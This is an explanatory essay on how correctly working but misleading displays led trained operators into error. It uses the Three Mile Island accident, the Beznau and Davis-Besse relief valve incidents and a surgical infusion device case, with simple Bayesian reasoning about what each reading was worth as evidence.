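# Correct but misleading indicators: how trained operators of automated systems are led into error

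## How a control room learns the state of a machine

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel correctly showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off. The licensed operators assumed from this that the valve had shut, but it stayed open for more than two hours.

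A correct but misleading indicator is a display that correctly shows the quantity or signal behind it, while its reader takes it to show something else. The light at Three Mile Island is the standard example, but anyone who runs a machine through instruments, such as a pilot flying on autopilot, can make the same mistake. This section follows a reading from the machine to the operator to show how this happens.

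### From the process to the operator's belief

Operators in a control room cannot see the water in a reactor, so they rely on instruments. A sensor responds to a physical process and produces a signal. Electronics process the signal into a usable form, sometimes combining several signals into one calculated number, and a display shows the result. The operators infer from the display what the machine is doing, and then act.

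In digital plants this chain has a branch, described in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Processed signals also go to a logic unit, which compares them with preset criteria and, depending on the result, sends commands to pumps and valves. Designers can feed a control-room display from any of these components, so two lights that have the same label and look identical to the operator may get their signals from different places. A light fed from the logic unit shows that a command was sent, while one fed from a sensor on the valve shows the valve's resulting position.

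The NRC report distinguishes an operator's mental model, a lasting understanding of how the plant works, from the situation model, the operator's picture of what the plant is doing right now. Operators build the situation model by using the mental model to interpret readings. Most errors seem to arise in this step. In simulator experiments from 1991 that the report cites, 70 percent of crew errors were errors of diagnosis. Such errors are also harder to catch than slips like pressing the wrong button, which an operator who understands the situation will probably notice when the plant responds oddly. An operator with a wrong picture can take one wrong action after another because each action fits the picture.

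Even careful operators usually have to infer the state of a machine from partial evidence, and they do it well most of the time. Woods and Cook point out in *Perspectives on Human Error* that evidence comes in over time and through noisy channels, that some of it appears only when someone intervenes to test the system, and that time pressure forces people to act before they have all of it. Choosing to wait for more evidence is also a decision made on partial evidence.

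### False displays and misleading ones

The simplest way for a display to cause a wrong belief is to show something false. When a sensor fails or drifts, the error passes to everything that uses its signal.

Processing can then make the error harder to spot. Take a straight-sided tank with one pipe in and one pipe out, and suppose the designers have saved money by installing only two sensors, one for the water level and one for the outflow. The computer works out the inflow from the other two:

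inflow = outflow + (floor area × rate of rise of the level)

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and the true level is steady. If the level sensor drifts upward by 1 centimetre a minute, the computer overstates the inflow by 20 litres a minute. The screen shows a rising level and more water entering than leaving. These readings are consistent, so the operator has no reason to suspect the sensor. With a third sensor on the inlet pipe, the screen would show a rising level but equal flows in and out. The level cannot rise when the flows are equal, so the operator would know that an instrument had failed.

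The tank is adapted from work by Reising and Sanderson, whose experiment the NRC report describes. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteurizer and diagnosed faults in either the process or the sensors. Each group had one of two display designs and either a full or a minimal set of sensors. Correct diagnoses stayed below 50 percent in every group but one, which had both the full set of sensors and a graphical display designed to show how the readings relate. Students are a poor guide to how often professionals would fail, but the arithmetic of the tank is the same for both.

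Professionals can guard against false readings by comparing them with true ones. At the Halden Reactor Project's simulator, researchers put two crews through five accident scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect indications. The crews noticed the bad instruments in most cases. Typically, someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew and they checked it against others, or they performed an operation that should have changed the reading, such as opening a valve, and saw no change. Two crews are too few to establish how often such checks succeed.

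A display can mislead even when it works correctly. A technician who tested the relief valve's light that morning would have found no fault between the signal and the bulb. The error came at the last step, when people inferred the valve's position from a light that showed only the state of its power supply. Operators can still catch such an error by comparing the light with other readings, but only if they doubt their interpretation of it. Checking that the light works will make them more confident in the wrong interpretation.

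Misreading is a separate problem, in which the instrument is right but the person takes the wrong value from it. Woods and Cook recount how investigators in 1947 blamed military air crashes on pilot error until the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits. The design of the displays and the layout of the controls predictably led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control fairly often, especially when they were busy. Woods and Cook therefore argue that an investigation should start with "human error" and look for what led to it. The same approach suits misleading displays, where the operator reads the value correctly but misunderstands what it means.

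### Four ways a true reading misleads

The simplest mechanism is a display that shows a command rather than the device's state. A command indication shows that a person or circuit sent an order to a device. A state indication comes from a sensor on the device and shows what the device did. The two agree while the equipment works, so operators can spend years reading a command indication as if it showed the device's state. They differ only when the device fails to carry out the order, and that is when the operator needs to know its actual state.

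In other cases, *a proxy stops tracking its target*. Engineers often cannot measure the quantity they care about, so they measure another that normally moves with it. At Three Mile Island, operators judged the amount of water in the whole cooling system by the water level in one tank. Two such quantities move together only under certain conditions, which an accident may change. The gauge then still measures its own quantity accurately, but that quantity no longer indicates the other.

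*An instrument may also be outside its valid range.* A needle resting against the top of its scale looks the same whether the true value is just above the limit or far beyond it. Sometimes the sensor can measure values that the display doesn't show. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer who sat on the President's Commission, wrote in a separate statement that the range of the instruments at Three Mile Island was adequate for diagnosing the accident, but that the operators' displays showed only part of it.

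Finally, *a number can change its meaning with the mode*, a setting of the automated system. On many household thermostats, "21" means the temperature of the room in one mode and the temperature the owner has asked for in another. Someone who has lost track of the mode reads the digits correctly but forms a false belief about the room. When an operator acts on such a belief and the control system responds in a way the operator did not intend, human-factors engineers call this a mode error.

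The categories overlap in some cases. The relief valve's light, for example, could be called a proxy for the valve's position that failed when the valve stuck. The distinction is still useful because the categories need different fixes. A sensor on the valve fixes a command indication, but another sensor on the thermostat wouldn't help a person who has forgotten which mode it is in.

### Supervising a machine through its displays

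Automation changes what operators do. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the standard account of their job. Supervisory control, in the strict sense, means that people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, which means it measures the result of each action and corrects for it, as a thermostat does with a heater. In a broader sense, the term also covers computers that condense data into summary displays, or turn an operator's order into detailed actions, without checking the result themselves.

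Sheridan and Hennessy write that a supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer", and so may not know whether the computer is correcting its own actions or merely issuing commands. They compare the arrangement to a manager who gives general directives to a staff and gets summaries back. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a step between monitoring and intervening, which is diagnosing problems. Apart from the planning, nearly all of this depends on what the displays show.

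In nuclear plants, automatic systems respond to extreme emergencies, which move too fast for people, while the crew takes the follow-up actions and manages less threatening failures. The President's Commission thought this division had led to complacency. Regulators and industry had studied the break of a huge pipe extensively, and they assumed that if they could control that, they didn't need to worry much about smaller accidents. But small failures are more common, and they are the ones people must handle by reading the instruments correctly.

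The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the first full account of what automation does to the operator in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to people, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is hard because the necessary skills fade without use, and knowledge of the plant becomes harder to recall when it is rarely needed. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observes that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Without it, an operator responding to an alarm has to act on minimal information, mostly what the panel shows.

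Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge calls monitoring an impossible task when the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person. The operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

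She adds that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. If the tank now has a controller that holds the level steady, and it springs a small leak, the controller opens the inlet a little further and the level gauge still correctly shows the normal value. An operator who watches the level sees no problem until the leak exceeds what the inlet can supply. Until then, only the inflow reveals the leak. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed having to open the valve more and more.

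*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment, and Bainbridge is careful not to overextend the argument. Operators who handle frequent alarms, for instance, get plenty of practice. The problem is worst in the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, and she concludes that these may need the greatest investment in training.

The computer can also serve as a decision aid, which gives a person a recommendation, classification or warning and leaves the decision to them. A decision aid may be a simple alarm or an AI model whose workings the user cannot inspect. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. Sheridan and Hennessy cite an early hint of this bias, a 1982 finding that relatively inexperienced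 operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they do it better and faster themselves.

### The reactor at Three Mile Island

The accident took place in the plant's second unit, a pressurized water reactor. The account below follows the President's Commission.

The *core*, which is the heat source, held some 100 tons of uranium in 36,816 thin metal rods. Neutron-absorbing control rods can drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the previous output. The core therefore needs cooling for a long time after shutdown.

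Water cools the fuel by circulating through a closed circuit called the *coolant loop*. Four large pumps push it past the fuel rods and on to two *steam generators*, where it flows through tubes and heats a separate supply of water outside them. That second supply boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The water in the coolant loop is far hotter than water boiling in a kettle, so the plant keeps it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch to keep it liquid. If the pressure falls far enough, the water starts to boil inside the loop. Steam cools the fuel less well than water does, and if enough water boils away, the top of the core is uncovered. At roughly 2,200°F, the metal of the rods begins to react with steam and break down. The fuel melts at about 5,200°F.

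The *pressurizer*, a tall tank connected to the loop, sets the loop's pressure. It normally holds 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Heating the water in the tank raises the steam pressure, cooling it lowers the pressure, and the steam presses on the water in the entire loop. The rest of the loop is normally full, so only the pressurizer has a water level to measure.

The pilot-operated relief valve (PORV), or *relief valve*, sits on top of the pressurizer. It opens when the pressure gets too high (2,255 pounds per square inch on the day of the accident) and lets steam and water escape through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building. It should close when the pressure drops to 2,205. If it sticks open, the cooling system leaks from the top, and the operators can stop the leak by closing the *block valve*, a backup in the same line.

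Engineers call any such leak a loss-of-coolant accident, whether the water leaves through a broken pipe or a stuck valve. The defence against it is *high pressure injection*, a set of emergency pumps that start automatically when the pressure drops sharply and can force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators can turn the pumps down or shut them off by hand if they conclude from their instruments that the reactor already has too much water.

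## Lights that report the command and not the result

At Three Mile Island, a control circuit opened the relief valve when the pressure in the cooling system reached its upper limit. The circuit sent power to a solenoid, an electromagnet that opened a small pilot valve, and the system's own pressure then pushed the main valve open. Once the pressure had fallen far enough, the circuit cut the power, which was the command to close. The pilot valve should then have shut, followed by the main valve.

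The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Nothing connected the light to the pilot valve or the main valve, so it would go off whether they closed or jammed.

The plant installed the light after the relief valve stuck open about a year before the accident. But because the light was wired to the power supply, it could reveal a valve that stayed open because it was still getting power, but not one that had jammed. Convenience may explain the choice, since the electrical signal already existed in the control circuit, while a position sensor would have needed new hardware on the valve.

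The plant's formal checks were unlikely to catch the weakness. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, applied its quality assurance programme only to equipment classed as "safety-related", and the relief valve was not. According to the President's Commission, the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

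### Two hours and 22 minutes

The accident began 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor's cooling water, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should. The reactor shut down 8 seconds into the accident and the pressure began to fall. At 13 seconds it was low enough that the valve should have closed. The light went off, but the valve stayed open.

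The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the crew shut the block valve at 6:22 a.m. (witnesses disagreed about whose idea this was). In the first 100 minutes the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. The operators drained some of this themselves through another line, because they had concluded from the water level in the pressurizer that the system was too full.

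Other indications on the same panels misled the crew because they showed that the emergency pumps for the steam generators had started as ordered, but not whether water was getting through. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator correctly noted that the pumps were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water, and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes.

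Here, though, the panel also had lights for the valve positions, which correctly showed that both valves were closed. The operator missed both lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, checked the valve lights, saw the problem and opened the valves. The delay added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome.

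A state indication can't help anyone who doesn't look at it, but one look was enough for Faust to find the fault.

### How much an unlit light should change a belief

The likelihood ratio gives a way to put a number on what the relief valve's light was worth as evidence. It is how many times more probable a reading is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, uses it as follows:

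odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose the circuit has cut the power, and the rival hypotheses are that the valve has stuck open and that it has closed. The light is off in both cases, so:

likelihood ratio = probability of "off" if stuck ÷ probability of "off" if closed = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so looking at the light should not change what an operator believes about the valve.

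Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the valves opened. For illustration, assume that a valve sticks once in 50 openings, which would be the rate if those nine failures had come from 450 openings. The operators should then have put the chance of a stuck valve at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, both before and after the light went off.

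The crew probably started from a lower figure, because Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers about the nine failures and its training programme did not emphasize them.

The light rules out one kind of fault. Suppose that in 1,000 openings the valve closes properly 970 times, jams open 20 times, and stays open 10 times because a faulty circuit keeps sending it power. Before looking at the light, an operator should put the chance of an open valve at 3 percent. If the light is off, the operator can rule out the 10 circuit faults, which leaves 20 open valves in 990 cases, or about 2 percent. The operator has learned that the circuit is working, but nothing about whether the valve has jammed.

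The greater harm comes from mistaking the light for a report of the valve's actual position. If a crew believes the light is driven by a position sensor that is right 99 times in 100, they will treat "off" as 99 times more likely when the valve has closed than when it is stuck open. They will then lower their estimate of the chance that it is stuck from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent.

This mistake makes later evidence less convincing. Suppose the crew then notice something that is ten times more likely if the valve is open than if it is closed. Someone who understands the light would raise their estimate of the chance that the valve is stuck from 2 percent to 17 percent, which is well worth investigating. The mistaken crew would raise theirs from 0.02 percent to 0.2 percent, and would need evidence 99 times stronger to be equally concerned.

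Real operators don't do these sums, but the example fits the finding of the President's Commission that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. It also shows that they need not have been careless or bad at weighing evidence, because someone who weighed every later sign perfectly would still have dismissed most of them after this one misunderstanding.

### The hot drain pipe

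One sign they dismissed was the temperature of the drain pipe, which steam from an open valve heated. Under one emergency procedure, a reading of 200°F indicated an open relief valve. Another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later recalled readings of around 230°F, and the highest recorded temperature was 285°F.

The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, which helps explain how the crew could have missed the open valve despite these numbers. The operators testified that the pipe normally ran hot because the relief valve or some other valve was leaking slightly. Zewe had found readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some of just over 200°F. The plant had kept running with the block valve open, in breach of its own procedure.

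The leak had made the 130°F threshold useless, because the pipe would be hotter than that whether or not the relief valve was stuck. The likelihood ratio of a reading above 130°F had therefore fallen to about 1, the same as for the light. The 200°F threshold was still somewhat useful, but less than whoever wrote the procedure presumably intended.

Zewe had a second explanation for the heat. Everyone knew that the relief valve had opened briefly, which would have sent hot steam down the pipe. He told the Commission that he expected the pipe to take some time to cool below 200°F. This was reasonable in the first few minutes but became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot.

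The table below illustrates this with rough numbers, again starting from a 2 percent chance that the valve is stuck. The figures for the light follow from its wiring, and those for 130°F are based on the pipe's recent history. The probabilities for 200°F are made up to show the effect of time. Each row considers one reading by itself.

| Reading | Probability if the valve has closed | Probability if it is stuck open | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance that it is stuck |
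|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Pipe above 130°F | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 2% |
| Pipe above 200°F, a few minutes after the valve opened | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| Pipe above 200°F, an hour later | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 17% |

The same reading becomes better evidence that the valve is open as the hour goes by, because a pipe below a closed valve should be cooling. Operators can use this evidence only if they go back to a reading they have already explained.

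A reading of 285°F should have counted as stronger evidence of an open relief valve than one of 205°F. How much stronger depends on how hot the pipe gets after the valve opens and closes normally. The plant had not given its operators adequate information about that, so they had no good way to judge how likely a given reading was if the valve had closed. Zewe also remembered a figure about 55 degrees below the recorded peak. If he never saw the higher readings, he had weaker evidence than investigators had later.

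Repairing the leak would have made the pipe temperature a useful warning again.

Even a 17 percent chance that the relief valve was stuck open would have been enough reason to close the block valve. If the relief valve was stuck, this would have stopped the leak and the pressure should have recovered. Otherwise, the rate at which the system lost water would not have changed, so the crew could also have learned whether the valve was stuck. The pressure began to rise after the crew closed the block valve at 6:22, but by then the water had dropped below the top of the core.

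### The stuck valve at Beznau in 1974

Five years earlier, operators at Beznau Unit 1, a Swiss reactor, had dealt with the same failure in minutes. The reactor's maker, Westinghouse, sent engineers to investigate. *Technical Report on Beznau Unit One Incident of August 20, 1974* (Lafaille, Galletly and colleagues, 1974) reconstructs what happened.

One of the plant's two turbines tripped at 11:20 a.m., and the valves that should have diverted its steam failed to open. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and both its relief valves opened. One closed 11 seconds later. The other had a large hidden flaw in its yoke, the cast-iron frame that supports the valve's moving parts. The yoke broke, and the valve could not close. Falling pressure shut down the reactor at 11:21.

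An operator stopped the leak by closing the isolation valve, Beznau's equivalent of the block valve. The plant's staff told the investigators that this happened two to three minutes after the trip. That figure is only a verbal report and may be a little low, since Lafaille and colleagues also write that the pressurizer filled about three minutes after the reactor shut down and that the operator acted after that. At the American plant Davis-Besse, where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, the delay was about 20 minutes.

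The Westinghouse report does not explain how the operator at Beznau recognized the stuck valve. The usual explanation for Beznau's speed is that its control room reportedly had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position, so the operators only had to look at it. The report describes no such indicator, so it gives little support to this contrast with Three Mile Island.

Its recommendations also fit poorly with the story. Lafaille and colleagues thought that operators needed a way to be certain whether each relief valve opens during a rise in pressure, an odd request if the control room already displayed the valves' positions. They suggested two alarms, each driven by the pressure signal that controls one of the valves. The engineers had just examined a valve that broke and stayed open, yet these alarms would have been command indications, showing when a valve was due to open but not whether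 it had opened or later closed.

The two accidents also differed in other ways:

- At Three Mile Island the steam generators ran out of water, which took away the reactor's normal means of cooling. At Beznau the supply of water to them fell but did not stop.
- Low pressure was what shut down the reactor at Beznau, so the crew knew at once that the pressure was falling too far. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut down while the pressure was still rising, and the fall that followed looked normal at first.
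- Beznau's emergency injection started only when the pressure and the pressurizer level were both low. This happened about 11 minutes after the shutdown, when the leak had already stopped. The crew at Three Mile Island had to decide what to do with their injection pumps while the valve was still open.

With so many differences, we can't attribute the gap between a few minutes and 142 minutes to an indicator, even if there was one. Beznau does show that a crew can find and isolate a stuck relief valve before it does serious harm. Lafaille and colleagues also judged that the plant could run safely with one relief valve isolated, because the automatic shutdown and a separate set of safety valves would still protect it from high pressure.

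The broken yoke also suggests a limit to position sensors, which measure the position of the part they are attached to. If a valve breaks, that part may no longer move with the disc that blocks the flow, so the sensor could correctly show "closed" while the valve is open. It would still detect a valve that had only jammed. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC called for American reactors to have position indication for their relief and safety valves.

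Another misleading result at Beznau came from a test. The valves that should have diverted the turbine's steam stayed shut because of a wiring error. Technicians had tested the valves' control circuit in two halves after maintenance, and each half passed. The wiring error was at the connection between the halves, so both results were correct but did not show that the whole circuit worked.

Few people outside Westinghouse seem to have learned of the incident at the time. In July 1979 Lanning, an NRC investigator, came across the company's internal report. He wrote a memorandum to his task leader, *Additional Precursor Event* (1979), in which he noted how similar the incident was to Three Mile Island and asked whether Westinghouse had ever reported it to the NRC or to its own customers. American reactor operators received the Westinghouse report that September, five years after the incident,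 with the NRC's *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979).

### An infusion device that was switched off

The problem also occurs outside reactors. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, an incident summary for chemical engineers, warns that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for a valve's position. *Behind Human Error* (2010), by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, describes a case in which hospital equipment misled its users in the same way.

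During heart surgery a patient's blood pressure rose, and a physician started an infusion device to deliver a drug that lowers it. The device controlled the flow of drug from a bag and used a sensor to count the drops. It soon sounded an alarm because it had detected no flow. The physician found a closed stopcock in the tubing, opened it and restarted the device, but the same alarm sounded. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling and the drug no longer seemed necessary, so the physician switched the device off.

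The blood pressure kept falling to a dangerous level. The team looked for a cause and saw that the device was off. They successfully treated the low pressure with other drugs. Later they found that the bag, which had been full at the start of the operation, was empty.

Investigators who reconstructed the events concluded that someone had assembled the device so that the drug could run through it unchecked. At first the closed stopcock blocked the flow and hid the mistake. Once the stopcock was open, the drug poured through in a continuous stream. The sensor could detect only separate drops, so the device gave the same alarm as when the stopcock was closed.

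The alarm was correct, since the sensor had counted no drops. But the alarm was about equally likely whether the patient was getting no drug or far too much, so it provided almost no evidence about which was happening. The team had just traced the same alarm to a blocked tube, so another blockage was the natural explanation.

Switching the device off cut its power but did not stop the drug from flowing. "Off" correctly described the controller, but the team thought the drug had stopped too. Like the light at Three Mile Island, this led them away from the correct explanation as they searched for it. The physicians were fairly experienced with these devices, so inexperience does not obviously explain the error. The best evidence that the drug was still flowing was the patient's blood pressure, which the team was watching closely and trying to attribute to other causes.

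## The water level that rose while the reactor lost water

The relief valve's light helps explain why the crew at Three Mile Island left the block valve open, but they turned down the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water because a gauge showed the pressurizer filling up. Some people later suspected that the gauge was faulty, but according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* (February 1980), the reading was probably correct. The pressurizer was filling while the reactor ran short of water.

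### How a leak can raise the level

The pressurizer level is a good guide to the total amount of water as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid. Water that the pumps add then raises the level, and a leak from the loop lowers it because the pressurizer drains to replace the lost water.

Temperature also affects the level, because water expands as it warms. The loop holds far more water than the tank, so a small expansion in the loop causes a large rise in the tank. Operators learn to allow for this. At Three Mile Island the water cooled and shrank after the reactor shut down, and 13 seconds into the accident the crew started a pump to top up the system.

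Once the loop contains steam, the level no longer indicates how much water the loop holds. At 580°F, a pound of water takes up about 14 times as much space once it has boiled, so a little boiling displaces a lot of water.

What the gauge then shows depends on where the leak is. If a pipe in the loop breaks, water runs out of the hole, the pressurizer drains, and at first the pressure and the level fall together. The relief valve sits above the water, in the steam at the top of the pressurizer, and a leak there works differently:

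1. Steam escapes through the valve, and the pressure falls throughout the system.
2. When the pressure is low enough, the hot water in the loop starts to boil.
3. The new steam pushes water out of the loop and up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve.
4. The level in the pressurizer rises, even though the system as a whole is losing water.

Some rough numbers show how this adds up. Start with the normal 800 cubic feet of water in the tank. Suppose that 100 cubic feet of it boils off and escapes through the valve, while 20 cubic feet of water in the loop turns to steam. That steam fills 280 cubic feet, so it pushes 260 cubic feet of water into the tank:

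water in the tank = 800 − 100 + 260 = 960 cubic feet

The amount of water in the tank has risen by 20 percent, and the gauge shows this correctly. Meanwhile, the system has lost 100 cubic feet of water, or about 750 gallons.

Whether water boils depends on both its pressure and its temperature. The loop was at roughly 580°F in the first minutes of the accident, and standard steam tables give the pressure at which water that hot will boil. The tables use absolute pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch higher than the plant's gauge readings, because the gauges measure only the pressure above that of the surrounding air.

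| Situation | Gauge pressure (psi) | Absolute pressure (psia) | Water boils at | Margin for water at 580°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,155 | 2,170 | 647°F | 67°F |
| Emergency injection starts (setting at the Davis-Besse plant) | 1,600 | 1,615 | 606°F | 26°F |
| Boiling begins | 1,310 | 1,325 | 580°F | none |

The loop at Three Mile Island began to boil about five and a half minutes into the accident.

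### Why the crew turned the pumps down

A reactor "goes solid" when water fills the cooling system, including the pressurizer. Steam in the pressurizer normally acts as a cushion, shrinking when the water expands and growing when the water contracts. Water hardly compresses, so without the steam a little extra water or heat can raise the pressure sharply. The operators had been trained to keep the system from going solid, because that would make the pressure harder to control and might damage the system.

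The level began a long rise 48 seconds into the accident, at first because the top-up pump was adding water faster than water was escaping through the valve. About a minute later the steam generators boiled dry, so the water in the loop warmed up and expanded. At two minutes the high pressure injection pumps started, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute.

Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, let the two injection pumps run for about two and a half minutes. He then shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rapid rise in the water level had led him to believe that too much water was being injected and that the system would soon be solid, or completely full of water.

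On this timeline, Frederick cut the injection about a minute before the loop began to boil. The level was still rising for ordinary reasons, so the gauge was still a fair guide to the amount of water in the system. His mistake was not foreseeing that, with the valve open, the system would start to empty once the pumps slowed down. When the loop did boil, the steam drove the level higher still, which made his decision look right, and the crew then began to drain water out.

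Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost an average of 320 gallons of water a minute, including what the crew drained. At full flow, the injection pumps could have supplied three times that. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had not throttled the pumps, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

Shortly after 5 a.m. the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the shaking would damage the pumps or the pipes. They followed their training and stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41.

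Stopping the pumps protected the equipment but removed the last strong flow through the core. Bert Dunn managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. He testified that the flow of steam could have cooled the reactor if the pumps had kept running (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 1979).

### The readings that together pointed to a leak

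The crew could have found the leak from the pressure and temperature, without checking the relief valve. After the injection pumps started, the pressure kept falling while the temperature became constant. As Physics Today reported, this combination should have alerted the operators to a loss-of-coolant accident.

Pumping 1,000 gallons a minute into a closed system should raise the pressure. If the pressure falls instead, the water is either shrinking as it cools or leaking out. The temperature was steady, so the water wasn't cooling, and the system had to be leaking.

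Both readings were displayed in the control room, but the operators had to combine them in their heads. The President's Commission noted that no instrument directly showed when the two together meant that the water was boiling. Plants later installed a meter for this. The operators understood in general terms what boiling in the loop was, but had no specific training in its dangers.

They also had little time before the first decision. Dunn testified that a very small leak is hard to identify, because the pressure also drops when too much cold water reaches the steam generators and overcools the reactor. Frank Walters, an engineer in the company's customer service department, did not believe an operator could tell the two apart in less than five minutes, though he thought ten or twenty would be enough. Frederick cut the injection after about four and a half minutes. By Walters's estimate,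 he could not yet have known whether there was a leak, and leaving the pumps on by mistake would have been much safer than cutting the injection by mistake.

More evidence arrived over the next half hour:

- At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. The water had come out of the open relief valve.
- At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that collects the valve's discharge.
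- At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal, a sign that steam was displacing water in the core.
- The temperature and pressure in the containment building rose rapidly, and the operators turned on its coolers and fans.

Frederick then took a call from another building about an instrument that showed more than six feet of water in the sump. He checked the control room computer, which showed the same level. Not knowing where the water came from, he recommended stopping the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water out of the building. This was sensible, but it treated the water as a separate problem.

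George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He later testified that he had never seen the level go so high while the pressure was low. He and the crew recognized that the combination was odd, but they did not take the level as a sign of boiling.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

Another crew had already faced the same readings. On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at about 9 percent power when a control system cut off water to one steam generator and soon to the other. Pressure rose in the reactor, which Babcock & Wilcox had also supplied. The relief valve's control circuit was missing a relay, so the valve opened and shut rapidly about nine times and then stuck open.

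The times in the table come from Babcock & Wilcox's *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977) and from the investigation of Three Mile Island. They are measured from the first loss of the steam generators' water supply.

| Event | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency injection starts | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Crew stops or cuts injection | 6 minutes | 4½ minutes |
| Loop begins to boil | about 8 minutes | 5½ minutes |
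| Crew closes the block valve | about 21 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Crew restarts strong injection | 49 minutes | about 200 minutes |

The two accidents were very similar until the loops boiled. Each crew let the injection run for about three minutes and cut it a minute or two before boiling began. At Davis-Besse the water level then rose past 320 inches, the top of its scale. The biggest difference was how long the crews took to find the leak.

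It is not clear what changed the minds of the Davis-Besse crew. Joseph Kelly, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated, spent two days at the plant and told the President's Commission that he didn't know how the operators had worked out what was happening. His assignment was to establish the sequence of events, so the fact that they had closed the block valve mattered more than their reason for closing it.

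Kelly listed signals the crew could have used. The disc on the discharge tank had burst, the drain pipe was hot, and the temperature and pressure in the reactor building had risen. Babcock & Wilcox also recorded two fire alarms caused by the escaping steam. The crew at Three Mile Island also had the burst disc, the hot pipe and the rising pressure, so the available signals alone don't explain the two-hour difference.

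The gauge still influenced the Davis-Besse crew after they found the leak. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the water level and their training made the operators reluctant to restart the injection, even after they understood why the level had gone off the scale.

After the operators closed the block valve, the steam in the loop began to condense, and the pressurizer drained to fill the space. Its water level therefore fell after the leak had stopped, just as it had risen during the leak. The operators restarted an injection pump 28 minutes after closing the valve to stop the level from falling.

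The Davis-Besse incident had no serious consequences, but its crew had advantages besides finding the leak sooner. The reactor was at 9 percent power, so there was much less heat to remove after shutdown than at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running at 97 percent. One of the emergency pumps for the steam generators worked properly, and the crew kept two of the four circulation pumps running throughout. Dunn wrote in 1978 that the same event at full power, in a reactor with well-used fuel, would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

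Davis-Besse's owner changed its own instructions. According to Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, operators now had to make sure that the pressurizer had no leak, such as a relief valve stuck open, before they stopped the injection pumps. That advice would have fitted the accident at Three Mile Island exactly, but the operators there did not receive it.

### Kelly's warning and Walters's reply

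Kelly presented his findings to about 30 colleagues at Babcock & Wilcox. Afterwards Dunn told him that cutting the injection could have damaged the core under different circumstances. In October Davis-Besse had a second incident involving the injection pumps, and Kelly went to see the company's simulator instructors. They assured him they taught operators to check the level, pressure and average temperature before stopping the pumps. None of them could understand why the Davis-Besse crew had done otherwise.

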